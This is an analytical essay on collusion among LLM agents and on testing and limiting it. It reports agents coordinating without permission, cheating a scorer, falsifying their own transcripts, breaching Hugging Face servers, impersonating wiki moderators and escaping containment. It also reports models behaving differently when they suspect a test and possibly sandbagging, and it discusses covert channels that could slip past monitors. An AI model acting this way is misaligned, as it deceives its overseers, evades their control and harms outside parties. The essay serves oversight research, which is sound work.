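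The auditor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who takes which ticket, even one that affected no one else, so it would presumably also flag two honest agents avoiding duplicate work. The experiment had no honest pairs, so it can't show how often this would happen. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* includes several groups that could reveal such false alarms. In one, agents coordinate honestly in private. In others, agents refuse instructions to collude, openly state a preference, or face costs that openly push the whole group towards the option the colluders would want. The operator then sets the detector's threshold so that it flags no more than a chosen share of honest episodes.

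The second countermeasure targeted false claims that a teammate was unavailable for meetings. Without it, agents believed the claim in 8 of 40 cases. When the researchers put a record of the teammate's true availability in every agent's prompt, agents believed it in none of 40 cases, although the colluders kept repeating it about as often. The result is encouraging, but this was the easiest version of the test because the agents were given the correct information. In practice, they would have to suspect a claim and decide to look it up.

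One countermeasure warns the colluders' teammates, and the other gives those teammates better information. Both reduce harm without restricting what the colluders can say to each other or needing to reduce their ability to agree on a plan. Each was tested at only one strength, against agents that had no chance to practise getting round it.

### Secrecy or extra communication?

The private channel let the pair talk without the others reading along, and it also gave them more messages than anyone else had. The researchers admit that they can't fully separate the two effects. An operator would need to know which one is responsible to choose between making the channel public and limiting the number of messages.

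An experiment with four conditions could separate them.

| | Pair has its usual number of messages | Pair has extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can read them | Ordinary team | Second channel that everyone can read |
| Only the pair can read some of them | Some public messages become private | Extra private channel |

*Colosseum* compares a team that has an extra private channel (bottom right of this table) with an ordinary team (top left). Suppose coalition advantage were 0 for the ordinary team, 1.5 with a second public channel, 0.5 when some messages became private, and 2.0 with an extra private channel. Extra messages would then add 1.5 with or without secrecy, while secrecy would add only 0.5 regardless of the extra messages. Making the extra channel public would therefore remove only a quarter of the advantage.

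In the bottom-left condition, coalition advantage can rise even if the pair is honest, because teammates hear less when the pair moves messages out of public view and may then choose worse tickets. The experiment should therefore include both pairs told to be helpful and pairs told to collude in all four conditions. It should also vary whether the pair knows that nobody else can read the channel. The unprompted agents may not have thought of their channel as secret, since their prompts described it like any other channel.

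The results are noisy, so such an experiment would need many runs. The rise in GPT-4.1-mini's advantage was only 0.29 times the typical variation between runs. By the standard formula, about 95 paired runs would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If secrecy accounted for half of the rise, an 80% chance of detecting its effect would take about 375 paired runs. This seems affordable, as all of the paper's experiments together cost about $2,000.

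### Sudden thresholds and phase diagrams

In the invented results for the code team, shortening messages from unlimited to 200 characters did almost nothing, but shortening them to 50 prevented most of the harm. Real restrictions may also do little until they are tight enough. The participant who proposed model organisms also proposed mapping collusion as a *phase diagram*. A phase diagram for water plots temperature against pressure, with lines showing where ice turns to liquid and liquid to vapour. For agents, the axes could be any two limits, such as message length and memory, and a line would separate the settings in which groups collude from those in which they don't.

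The earlier prisoner's dilemma gives a small example. One axis is the delay before a player discovers cheating, and the other is the chance of keeping the same partner after each round. For players who give the next round a weight of δ = 0.95, the line between collusion and no collusion is as follows.

| Chance of keeping the same partner | Rounds of delay needed to stop collusion |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14 |
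| 95% | 7 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |

An operator who never changes the agents' partners and lengthens the delay one round at a time might well give up at 13 rounds, one step before the limit would have worked. Loosening a limit that works is a more dangerous mistake. If the delay is 5 rounds and agents have a 90% chance of keeping their partners, an operator who sees no collusion may think it safe to cut the delay to 4 rounds, and all of the collusion could come back. With a threshold like this, tightening a limit step by step can help the operator find the threshold, but the operator can't assume that each step makes the team a little safer.

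Collusion among LLM agents is unlikely to stop at a perfectly sharp threshold. Sharp transitions in physics depend on enormous numbers of particles, and in a team of three the probability of collusion would more likely fall gradually. A test that ends too early can also make a gradual change look sudden. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments, two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach sustained collusion, three took 208 and four took 542. Five sellers never reached it in ten runs, but each run stopped after 1,000 rounds, so they may be unable to collude or may just need longer. An operator should record how long collusion takes as well as whether it happens. The jump from 208 rounds to 542 was a sign that the sellers were getting close to a limit, even though groups of four still colluded.

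The strength at which a restriction works may also depend on whether the agents are already colluding. Collusion can persist in conditions that would not have started it, as it did in Cahyono's pairs after the reward stopped. Testing fresh agents at every strength shows how strong a restriction must be to prevent collusion, but to find the strength that ends it, the operator has to apply the restriction to a team that already colludes.

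### Agents that suspect a test

All of these tests assume that agents behave in a test as they would at work, which is getting harder to believe. According to 凤凰网's account of AISI's December findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test before its release. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

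A model may consider that it is being tested without changing its behavior, but if its behavior does change, the test can hide the effect of a restriction. Suppose a team that doesn't suspect a test would collude in 40% of runs without a limit and 20% with it. About 80 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Then suppose, as an extreme case, that the agents suspect a test in 96% of runs and never collude when they do. The operator would see rates of 1.6% and 0.8%, and would need about 2,900 runs of each kind to detect the difference. With a hundred runs, the team would look safe with or without the limit.

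Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the description was correct.

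This may explain a result in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The line tells the model both that it is being tested and what the test is for, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the purpose is what matters. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

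Knowing how often a model suspects a test is therefore not enough. Anthropic linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. *Colosseum* doesn't measure awareness, though its researchers tried to reduce it by making the tasks realistic and varying them at random.

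An operator can measure the effect of test awareness by running the same test with three prompts. The first doesn't mention a test, the second says that the test measures collusion, and the third says that it measures something else, such as speed. If the restriction reduces collusion by a similar amount under all three, awareness probably isn't producing the result. If the agents collude only when they believe the test is about speed, the first two versions measured good behaviour under observation.

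Agents instructed to collude have no reason to hide their willingness, but a capable model might deliberately coordinate badly so that a weak restriction looks strong. Training helps because an agent that holds back during training loses reward. The operator can also include easy versions of the task, with no restriction and an obvious way to collude. A pair that fails those isn't doing its best, and its failures under a restriction should not count as evidence that the restriction works.

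## Two cases in which OpenAI agents coordinated without permission

In tests like these, agents can collude because a researcher gives them a channel or tells them to. In two cases in 2026, agents found each other without a researcher doing either. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep apart shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. In May and June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI agents shared answers on a public wiki.

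*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the July agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This was far too much to read, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch the agents doing the analysis lying, but doubt that they would have noticed.

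### How the July group formed

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. Many agents were accidentally given impossible tasks, because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in.

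Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks started the main message board by asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and within six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some of the growth came from agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, rather than from news spreading among the original ones. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

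Agents had already used an earlier board, which OpenAI erased when it rebuilt an overloaded internal service on 5 and 6 July. The company restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents were communicating again within about a day. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model had trained while the earlier board existed. Erasing the board evidently did not remove what the model had learned.

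### How the agents divided the work

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't think this would be enough, because they had read the paper about the test and believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Over the next days, they worked together mostly on finding a way to fool this scorer.

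About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget took over the founder's notes and became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active, and recipients often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with it. Other agents ran the attack on Hugging Face and assigned participants to separate parts of it. The group also developed rules for claiming a shared resource, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan.

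The investigators believe that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. The clearest example is what it learned about the scorer. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't learn from how that answer is scored. In a group, one agent can submit and the others can learn from the result. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to take part in such experiments, even at the risk of failing their own tasks. One volunteer's run revealed part of how the scorer worked. But nobody ran the same model for as long without a board, so the claim about single agents is an untested judgement.

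During the attack, OpenAI reports, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Where coordination broke down

The agents often got in each other's way. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had changed shared work it had asked everyone to leave alone. A third volunteered for a dangerous test and never reported back, and others then warned against repeating it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint that one agent's automated updates were blocking the others and that it had ignored requests to pause.

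The agents' worst mistake was a shared one, in which hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. As Wijk and colleagues explain, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have passed with the flags they had on the first evening. Nearly all were copies of one model, and they relied on the same paper and board. Adding agents gave the group more labour but apparently little independent judgement, much as Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent ones.

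The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process probably ended their runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The alert that uncovered the whole incident came only on 19 July, from OpenAI's security monitoring.

### What the agents were trying to do

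Wijk and colleagues had their AI analysts classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
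| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the agents. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, so small differences in the table mean little. But fewer agents were motivated mainly by helping others than the investigators' many examples of sacrifices for "the collective" might suggest. Most of the agents seem to have joined because they had the same problem, and loyalty to the group may have mattered more for keeping the work going than for getting them to join.

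Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the "task [is] impossible, peers doing it", and continued. Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. OpenAI also found agents that read the board and refused to take part. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in.

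The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and at least 20% were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, all of which appear to be small tests. The only stated reason the investigators found for the tampering was to fool the scorer. They found only rare, weak reasoning about hiding from people, mostly from people at Hugging Face or other targets.

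This is only partly reassuring. A falsified transcript misleads any person who reads it, whoever it was meant for. The investigators also searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. The search could have missed subtler deception, particularly because GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

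### Was it collusion?

Defining collusion as a secret agreement doesn't settle whether these agents colluded, because people can disagree about whether deceiving an automated overseer counts as secrecy. The agents made little effort to hide from their developers, but they went to great lengths to deceive the scorer, which they thought was checking their work on the developers' behalf.

Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion, which requires that the colluders gain and another player lose, is an awkward fit for this case. The agents hoped for better scores, but their work on the scorer couldn't have earned them any, since the flags were enough. Rose and colleagues thought that no agent ended up worse off, which may not be quite right. Some volunteers gave up runs that could have passed because they believed they had already spoiled their own chances. Judged by payoff, these volunteers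 look like victims, although they had agreed to give up their runs, sometimes under pressure.

It is also unclear whether the agents thought they were conspiring. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents on some tasks, and one of its researchers suggested to Wijk and colleagues that this might explain why the agents accepted assignments from the board. An agent that mistakes a stranger's message for a legitimate instruction is more gullible than disloyal. But such mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because only a quarter of the agents in the table cited an assignment, and many knew that the attack was out of bounds.

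The case best fits the broader definitions, which cover cooperation against the people or the objective that agents were meant to serve. Each agent was supposed to show what it could do alone with a specified weakness, but the agents worked together to fake the result.

### The public wiki

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on an old, little-used German-language wiki. It says the agents "colluded", meaning that they cooperated to gain an advantage in a way their developers didn't intend.

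The agents were answering series of questions, usually five, by looking things up on the web. They had plenty of time for the first question and a long break after it, but sometimes only about a minute for each later one, so an answer that another agent had already found was very useful. The agents could read the internet but weren't supposed to write to it. They first managed to post on the wiki on 24 May, and mostly listed useful links. On 16 June activity jumped, and they began to address each other directly, pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. One agent claimed success with another's method 14 minutes after it appeared.

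The authors could see only the agents' posts, not their chains of thought, and don't know whether the task was part of training or testing. Several of their main conclusions are inferences.

| Inference | Evidence | Why it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agents were OpenAI's | They said so | Anyone can give a false name on a wiki |
| OpenAI discovered the posts | Visits from OpenAI-related addresses began on 21 June, with 33 addresses on 26 June | The visitors may not have understood what they saw |
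| OpenAI stopped the activity | Posting nearly ended on 22 June | The run may simply have finished |
| This group was separate from the July one | The tasks and the place of communication were different | The agents may have shared a model or some training |

The first inference seems the safest, because the visits from OpenAI's addresses support it too. The third depends mostly on timing.

The wiki agents also dealt with people, which the July agents mostly didn't. One noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages and made a backup meant to last longer. Others impersonated the site's moderators. The administrator wasn't responsible for overseeing these agents, and without access to their reasoning, nobody can tell whether they thought a person was deleting the pages. Still, it would be unwise to conclude from the July case that agents like these only try to get around software.

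### OpenAI's explanation and what it changed

OpenAI identifies four kinds of misbehaviour behind the July attack: the agents cheated to get a better score, kept going when a task appeared impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. The company believes the unauthorised communication arose from training in which some agents had an official tool for working together. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised a substitute, and training then rewarded them for it. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

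OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs. The monitors that read chains of thought in much of the company's other work weren't running on these tests.

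In August, OpenAI announced stricter isolation, clearer authority to stop a run, and chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also changing what it rewards in training, so that agents learn to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. The isolation is meant to limit agents' capacity to coordinate, and the training is meant to reduce their propensity to do so.

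The first round of changes wasn't enough. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, and that the mechanism for stopping it failed. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). In October, the company said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

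OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the research safeguards keep training offline, stop a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and let staff halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

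That is fast enough for a group like the one in July, whose agents would have posted about six messages or files in 35 seconds at their average rate. The delay in July was in noticing the group, since the main board had existed for more than ten days before the alert on 19 July. Under the August rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The July agents would have posted nearly 300 more items in that time, far fewer than 70,000.

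### Would simple measures have been enough?

One participant in the 2026 debate about collusion thought these agents were eager to coordinate but would have been easy to stop. Much of OpenAI's evidence supports this. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, giving the agents the instructions and surrounding software of its public products cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

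Better tasks might have helped as well. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing the impossible tasks, or letting agents report them without penalty, would have removed most of the agents' reason to form the group.

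These estimates probably overstate somewhat how well the measures work. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so this misbehaviour was easier for them to detect than a new kind would be. The product instructions affect how inclined agents are to misbehave, and that effect may not last if the wording changes or a model pursues its goal more persistently. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff knew about the message board and let the run continue.

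Cotra, one of the three investigators, is less optimistic. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes. Cotra wants developers to make models that aren't motivated to cheat, and wants rules that apply to every developer.

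The escape in September supports Cotra's view, since it came after OpenAI had begun to strengthen its defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, also supports it. The company had its strongest models attack the new containment, and they found weaknesses, including ways to communicate across isolated tasks. But this kind of test is meant to find such weaknesses, and it is much better for OpenAI's own testers to find them first.

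The two views are about different groups of agents. Simple measures would probably have stopped the July agents, or at least ended the attack much sooner, because those agents wrote down their plans and did little to hide them from people. A more capable group that tried to hide its plans might defeat the same measures. Training agents not to cheat is not guaranteed to work either, so it is not a substitute for containment.

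### Capacity, propensity and frequency

The July case shows that over a thousand agents, mostly copies of one model, could organise themselves within days despite an arrangement meant to isolate them. This is only a lower limit on their capacity to coordinate, since a group that made fewer mistakes or had more time might have done better. An operator also can't learn from the case how much a particular restriction would have reduced that capacity, because there was no comparable group with the restriction in place.

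The agents' propensity to coordinate is harder to judge. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. But that share depended on how hard an agent's task was, how long it ran and whether it came across the board, as well as on its willingness. The agents active during the attack, for which the rate was over 90%, were probably more willing than most, because many of them had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Neither figure is a good guide to how agents would behave on ordinary work with product safeguards.

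The two cases are even weaker evidence of how often this happens. Both were discovered partly because they were conspicuous, one through a security breach at another company and the other through a wiki that kept a public record of its edits. If only one such group in ten left traces this obvious, two known cases would suggest about twenty in all. The agents also apparently came from one company within a few months, so the cases may have a common cause and shouldn't count as independent samples. Searching a random sample of runs, including those that raised no alarm, would give a better estimate. OpenAI has reviewed millions of past runs and describes improvised communication as rare in training, but it can count only the cases its monitors detect.

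## Judging how likely collusion remains

After a good test, the operator of the code team knows how often the tested agents managed to collude under a restriction. The chance that collusion will cause harm in real work also depends on how often the agents get an opportunity to collude, how likely they are to take it and how soon somebody notices.

### Four factors

For a faulty change to do harm through collusion, four things have to happen:

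- *Opportunity*: a change comes up whose fault the writer and the checker could both gain by hiding.
- *Motive*: both are inclined to hide it.
- *Ability*: they can coordinate well enough, under the restriction, to get it approved.
- *Failure to notice in time*: nobody stops the change before it does harm.

With O, M, A and F for these, the probability of harm is

P(O) × P(M | O) × P(A | O, M) × P(F | O, M, A),

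where the bar means "given". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) divides a related question in a similar way. It concerns rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or control. METR concluded that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one, but couldn't have made it very robust.

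Each factor needs its own evidence. The operator can judge opportunity mostly from the team's design, by asking which roles could gain from a hidden fault. Ordinary work gives some evidence about motive, as long as the agents don't suspect a test. The trials with trained colluders measure ability. If the colluders fail all 100 trials, the operator still can't claim a success rate much below 3%, because colluders who succeed 3% of the time would fail all 100 about one time in 20.

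The fourth factor is easy to underestimate, because detection helps only if it comes before the harm. Suppose audits eventually find 90% of collusive changes, but only a third of those before the change does harm. The failure rate is then 70%, not 10%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a delay. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and in July reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. These incidents were break-ins, not collusion, but a colluding code team could do a lot of damage if it went undetected for the same seven months.

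### When one cause drives all four

Suppose the operator estimates the four factors separately for a given month and gets about 10% for each. Multiplying them gives about 1 in 10,000, which sounds very safe.

Now suppose the writer, the checker and the monitor that reads their messages all run on one model, and there is a 10% chance that training left it with a flaw that makes it prioritize passing tests over writing correct code. The flaw would make four factors more likely: the writer produces faults worth hiding, both agents are inclined to let them through, they settle on the same excuse, and the monitor accepts it. Say each factor has a probability of 80% with the flaw and 2% without it. Each then averages 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 9.8%, which is what the operator found.

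| Factor | Estimated separately | Given the factors above it |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Motive | 9.8% | 66% |
| Ability | 9.8% | 80% |
| Failure to notice in time | 9.8% | 80% |
| Product | 0.009% | 4.1% |

The right-hand column is correct, and its product is more than 400 times as large. Once an opportunity has arisen and both agents want to use it, the model almost certainly has the flaw, so the remaining factors offer little protection. The flaw also persists from month to month, so over a year the risk approaches 10%, the chance that the model is flawed. The separate estimates would give about 0.1%.

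This changes which measures are worth adopting. A tighter message limit that halves the flawed agents' ability would halve the monthly risk, to about 2%. A monitor built on a different model, which fails 9.8% of the time whether or not the first model has the flaw, would cut the risk to 0.5%. Real monitors would reduce it less, because models from different developers share many of their errors.

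Dependence can also make the product of the separate estimates too high, as when the most willing agents are usually the easiest to catch. OpenAI's agents in July, for example, were very eager to coordinate, but they also wrote their plans down. To find out which way the error goes, the operator should measure each factor in runs where the earlier ones were present. A monitor's score on messages from agents that actually colluded is much more useful than its score on messages written for a test.

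### Strategic confinement

A low average for ability can mislead in another way, because agents may choose what to do with the little communication they have. Schroeder de Witt accepts that narrowing a channel, as Lampson advised, limits how much information can leak, but denies that it limits the harm. The argument has five steps:

1. The agents need some channel to do useful work. The operator can narrow it but can't close it.
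2. The agents know many of the same things about the world, so they share focal points. Each can expect the other to pick out the same fact as the important one.
3. The sender looks through what it knows for the fact that would do the most damage in the other agent's hands.
4. Both agents already know which question the message answers, so the message only has to contain the answer. For a yes-or-no question, that takes at most one bit.
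5. The receiver acts on the answer, and the harm can be as great as if it had seen everything.

Agents differ from the programs Lampson had in mind at the second and third steps. A badly written program might leak parts of a customer's file, but nothing would lead it to leak the credit score first.

Two hypothetical confidential records each contain 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, and full disclosure of either would cost $1 million. In the first record, every fact accounts for $1,000 of the harm. In the second, all of the harm comes from one fact, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis. The operator has limited the leak to 10 bits.

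| What leaks | Harm spread evenly | Harm in one fact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 facts at random | $10,000 | $10,000 on average |
| 10 facts the agents choose | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 fact the agents choose | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The two records are equally risky on average when leaks are random, so a test with careless programs wouldn't distinguish them. When agents choose what to leak, the limit prevents 99% of the harm from the first record but none from the second. Tightening the limit from 10 bits to one cuts the remaining harm from the first record tenfold but doesn't reduce the harm from the second.

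The same thing can happen on the code team. In the earlier example, the writer needed 10 bits to tell the checker which of 1,024 files to leave alone. If both agents would expect that file to be the one that handles passwords, the writer doesn't have to name it and needs only one bit to say whether today's change is the one to pass.

Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is compression, with shared knowledge serving as a codebook, and that Lampson's limit already allows for any code the agents might use. But the agents decide what survives the compression, and can decide by how much damage it will do. Researchers who study information flow already recognize that a leak's harm need not match its size, and weigh leaks by their value to an attacker. In their models that value is given in advance, whereas here the agents can select the most useful fact themselves, using shared knowledge that the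 overseer may not have.

### When a capacity limit does limit harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would let an operator infer a limit on harm from a limit on capacity.

**The sender is not strategic.** The writer on the code team fails this condition because it is an LLM agent that can plan. Parts of its output could still meet the condition. If ordinary software fills in the list of changed files, the writer doesn't control how the list looks and can't use it to send a message of its choosing. The writer still produces the code itself, and a proof that the code is correct would not certify the agent that wrote it.

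**The agents lack the shared knowledge to single out a harmful fact.** An operator can work towards this condition by using different models, shuffling the order of files and telling each agent only what its role requires. But it is a weak condition to rely on for a code team, because the harmful fact is whether a change contains a fault, and the operator has told both agents to think about faults.

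**The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.** Entropy is the average number of bits needed to convey an answer. It is one bit for an evenly balanced yes-or-no question and less for a lopsided one. If the writer wants the checker to pass one change in 20, telling the checker whether to pass a given change takes about 0.29 bits on average. Under the earlier limit of 0.01 spare bits per message, 20 messages about a change meet the condition because they carry at most 0.2 bits, but 30 messages can carry 0.3 and fail it. The writer could also use messages about earlier changes to arrange a later one, so the operator has to count every message the checker can remember or start each change with a fresh checker.

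The third condition is weaker than it looks. If the channel carries half a bit about an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, the receiver can answer correctly up to 89% of the time instead of 50%. Schroeder de Witt also gives a stricter version, which requires that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact, and an operator should use that one.

An ordinary capacity limit works well when harm is spread across many changes. Suppose the writer wants the checker to pass 100 faulty changes scattered unpredictably among 1,000. Specifying which ones takes about 464 bits, while specifying a single change takes 10. A 10-bit limit would prevent most of a plan that needed all 100, but the writer could still identify one change. To decide whether the limit is good enough, the operator has to consider how much harm the worst single change could do.

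### What the argument leaves open

This worst-case argument shows that a small channel *can* be enough for great harm if a fact is both short and very damaging. It includes no estimate of how often such facts exist or how often agents would use them. Of the four factors, it removes a reason to think ability is low, but does not change the assessment of motive or opportunity.

It also assumes that both agents want the harmful result. If the checker earns its score by finding faults, a hint from the writer that today's change needs only a light review is a good reason to look harder. Shared knowledge helps the checker understand the hint but doesn't give it a reason to go along with it. Schroeder de Witt notes that suitable goals could keep agents from harmful outcomes even when nothing limits their reasoning or shared knowledge.

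The step about focal points needs more evidence. LLMs often make the same choice in simple matching games, but choosing the same evening of the week is much easier than independently identifying the most damaging fact in a long record. In Shirnin and Kudelya's informal trials, readers that didn't know they were playing a game missed the writer's hints. Schroeder de Witt cites preliminary work suggesting that this kind of coordination depends on shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge. An operator could test the step directly by giving separate instances the same record, asking each for the most damaging yes-or-no fact in it and counting how often they agree. If they agreed only 5% of the time, a one-bit limit would offer real protection, at least until the agents could make a plan.

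So the argument is strongest against the inference that agents can hardly do any harm because they can hardly communicate. An operator who has made that inference needs another reason to believe its conclusion.

### Does rising capability favour the agents?

Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to get worse as models improve, because the skills that help agents collude are the ones customers pay for. Planning and understanding other agents help them signal, and software skills help them build channels. Overseers will also have better models, but they would mainly use them to read messages, probe agents and narrow channels. Agents can counter each of these by disguising their messages, checking whom they are dealing with and choosing what to send. For instance, if agents can verify one another's identity, an overseer can no longer pose as a fellow colluder to see how they respond.

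The best reply is that overseers can use their extra capability to check the agents' work instead of monitoring their communication. A stronger model can write more thorough tests, rebuild a piece of code independently and compare the two versions, or prove that a change has no effect outside one part of the program. If software can check the proof, it doesn't matter what the model that wrote the change and the model that reviewed it have said to each other. The operator can also release each change to 1% of users first and withdraw it automatically if something breaks. A fault that would have cost $1 million then costs about $10,000, provided that it shows up during the trial and the damage is proportional to the number of users.

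Overseers have some other advantages that hold steady or grow as AI becomes more capable. They choose the team's structure and rewards, and they can rerun an agent from a saved point as often as they like, while the agents may get only one attempt. Better training might also reduce the agents' motive to collude.

This reply accepts a good part of the original argument. Schroeder de Witt also recommends designing systems so that undetected communication can't cause unacceptable harm, and working on incentives and on what agents know in common, but admits that it is far from clear how anyone would control what agents know in common. The remaining disagreement is about how much of an agent's work overseers can check by its results. The overseers' prospects look fairly good for code with a precise specification. A checker's judgement that a design will cause trouble in two years is much harder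 to verify, and the agents may well keep the advantage there. Faults that stay dormant during a staged release are also a problem.

### A low risk that depends on limited capability

Developers already have to make such overall judgements about their models, though not specifically about collusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that the company's models would cause a catastrophe by misusing their access inside an organisation. It covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model used only internally. Two of the eight routes to harm it considers resemble collusion across time, because a model would plant code or training data to help later misaligned models.

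Anthropic rates this risk as low. It divides the risk by type of misalignment, and for each type multiplies the probability that it occurs, the harm expected if it does and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, calls this an accounting identity that is true but only useful if somebody can measure the parts. Several of these estimates could also be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. Mowshowitz reports that the company concedes that if this claim is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. Models that could hide well would undermine the evidence about both their motives and the monitoring.

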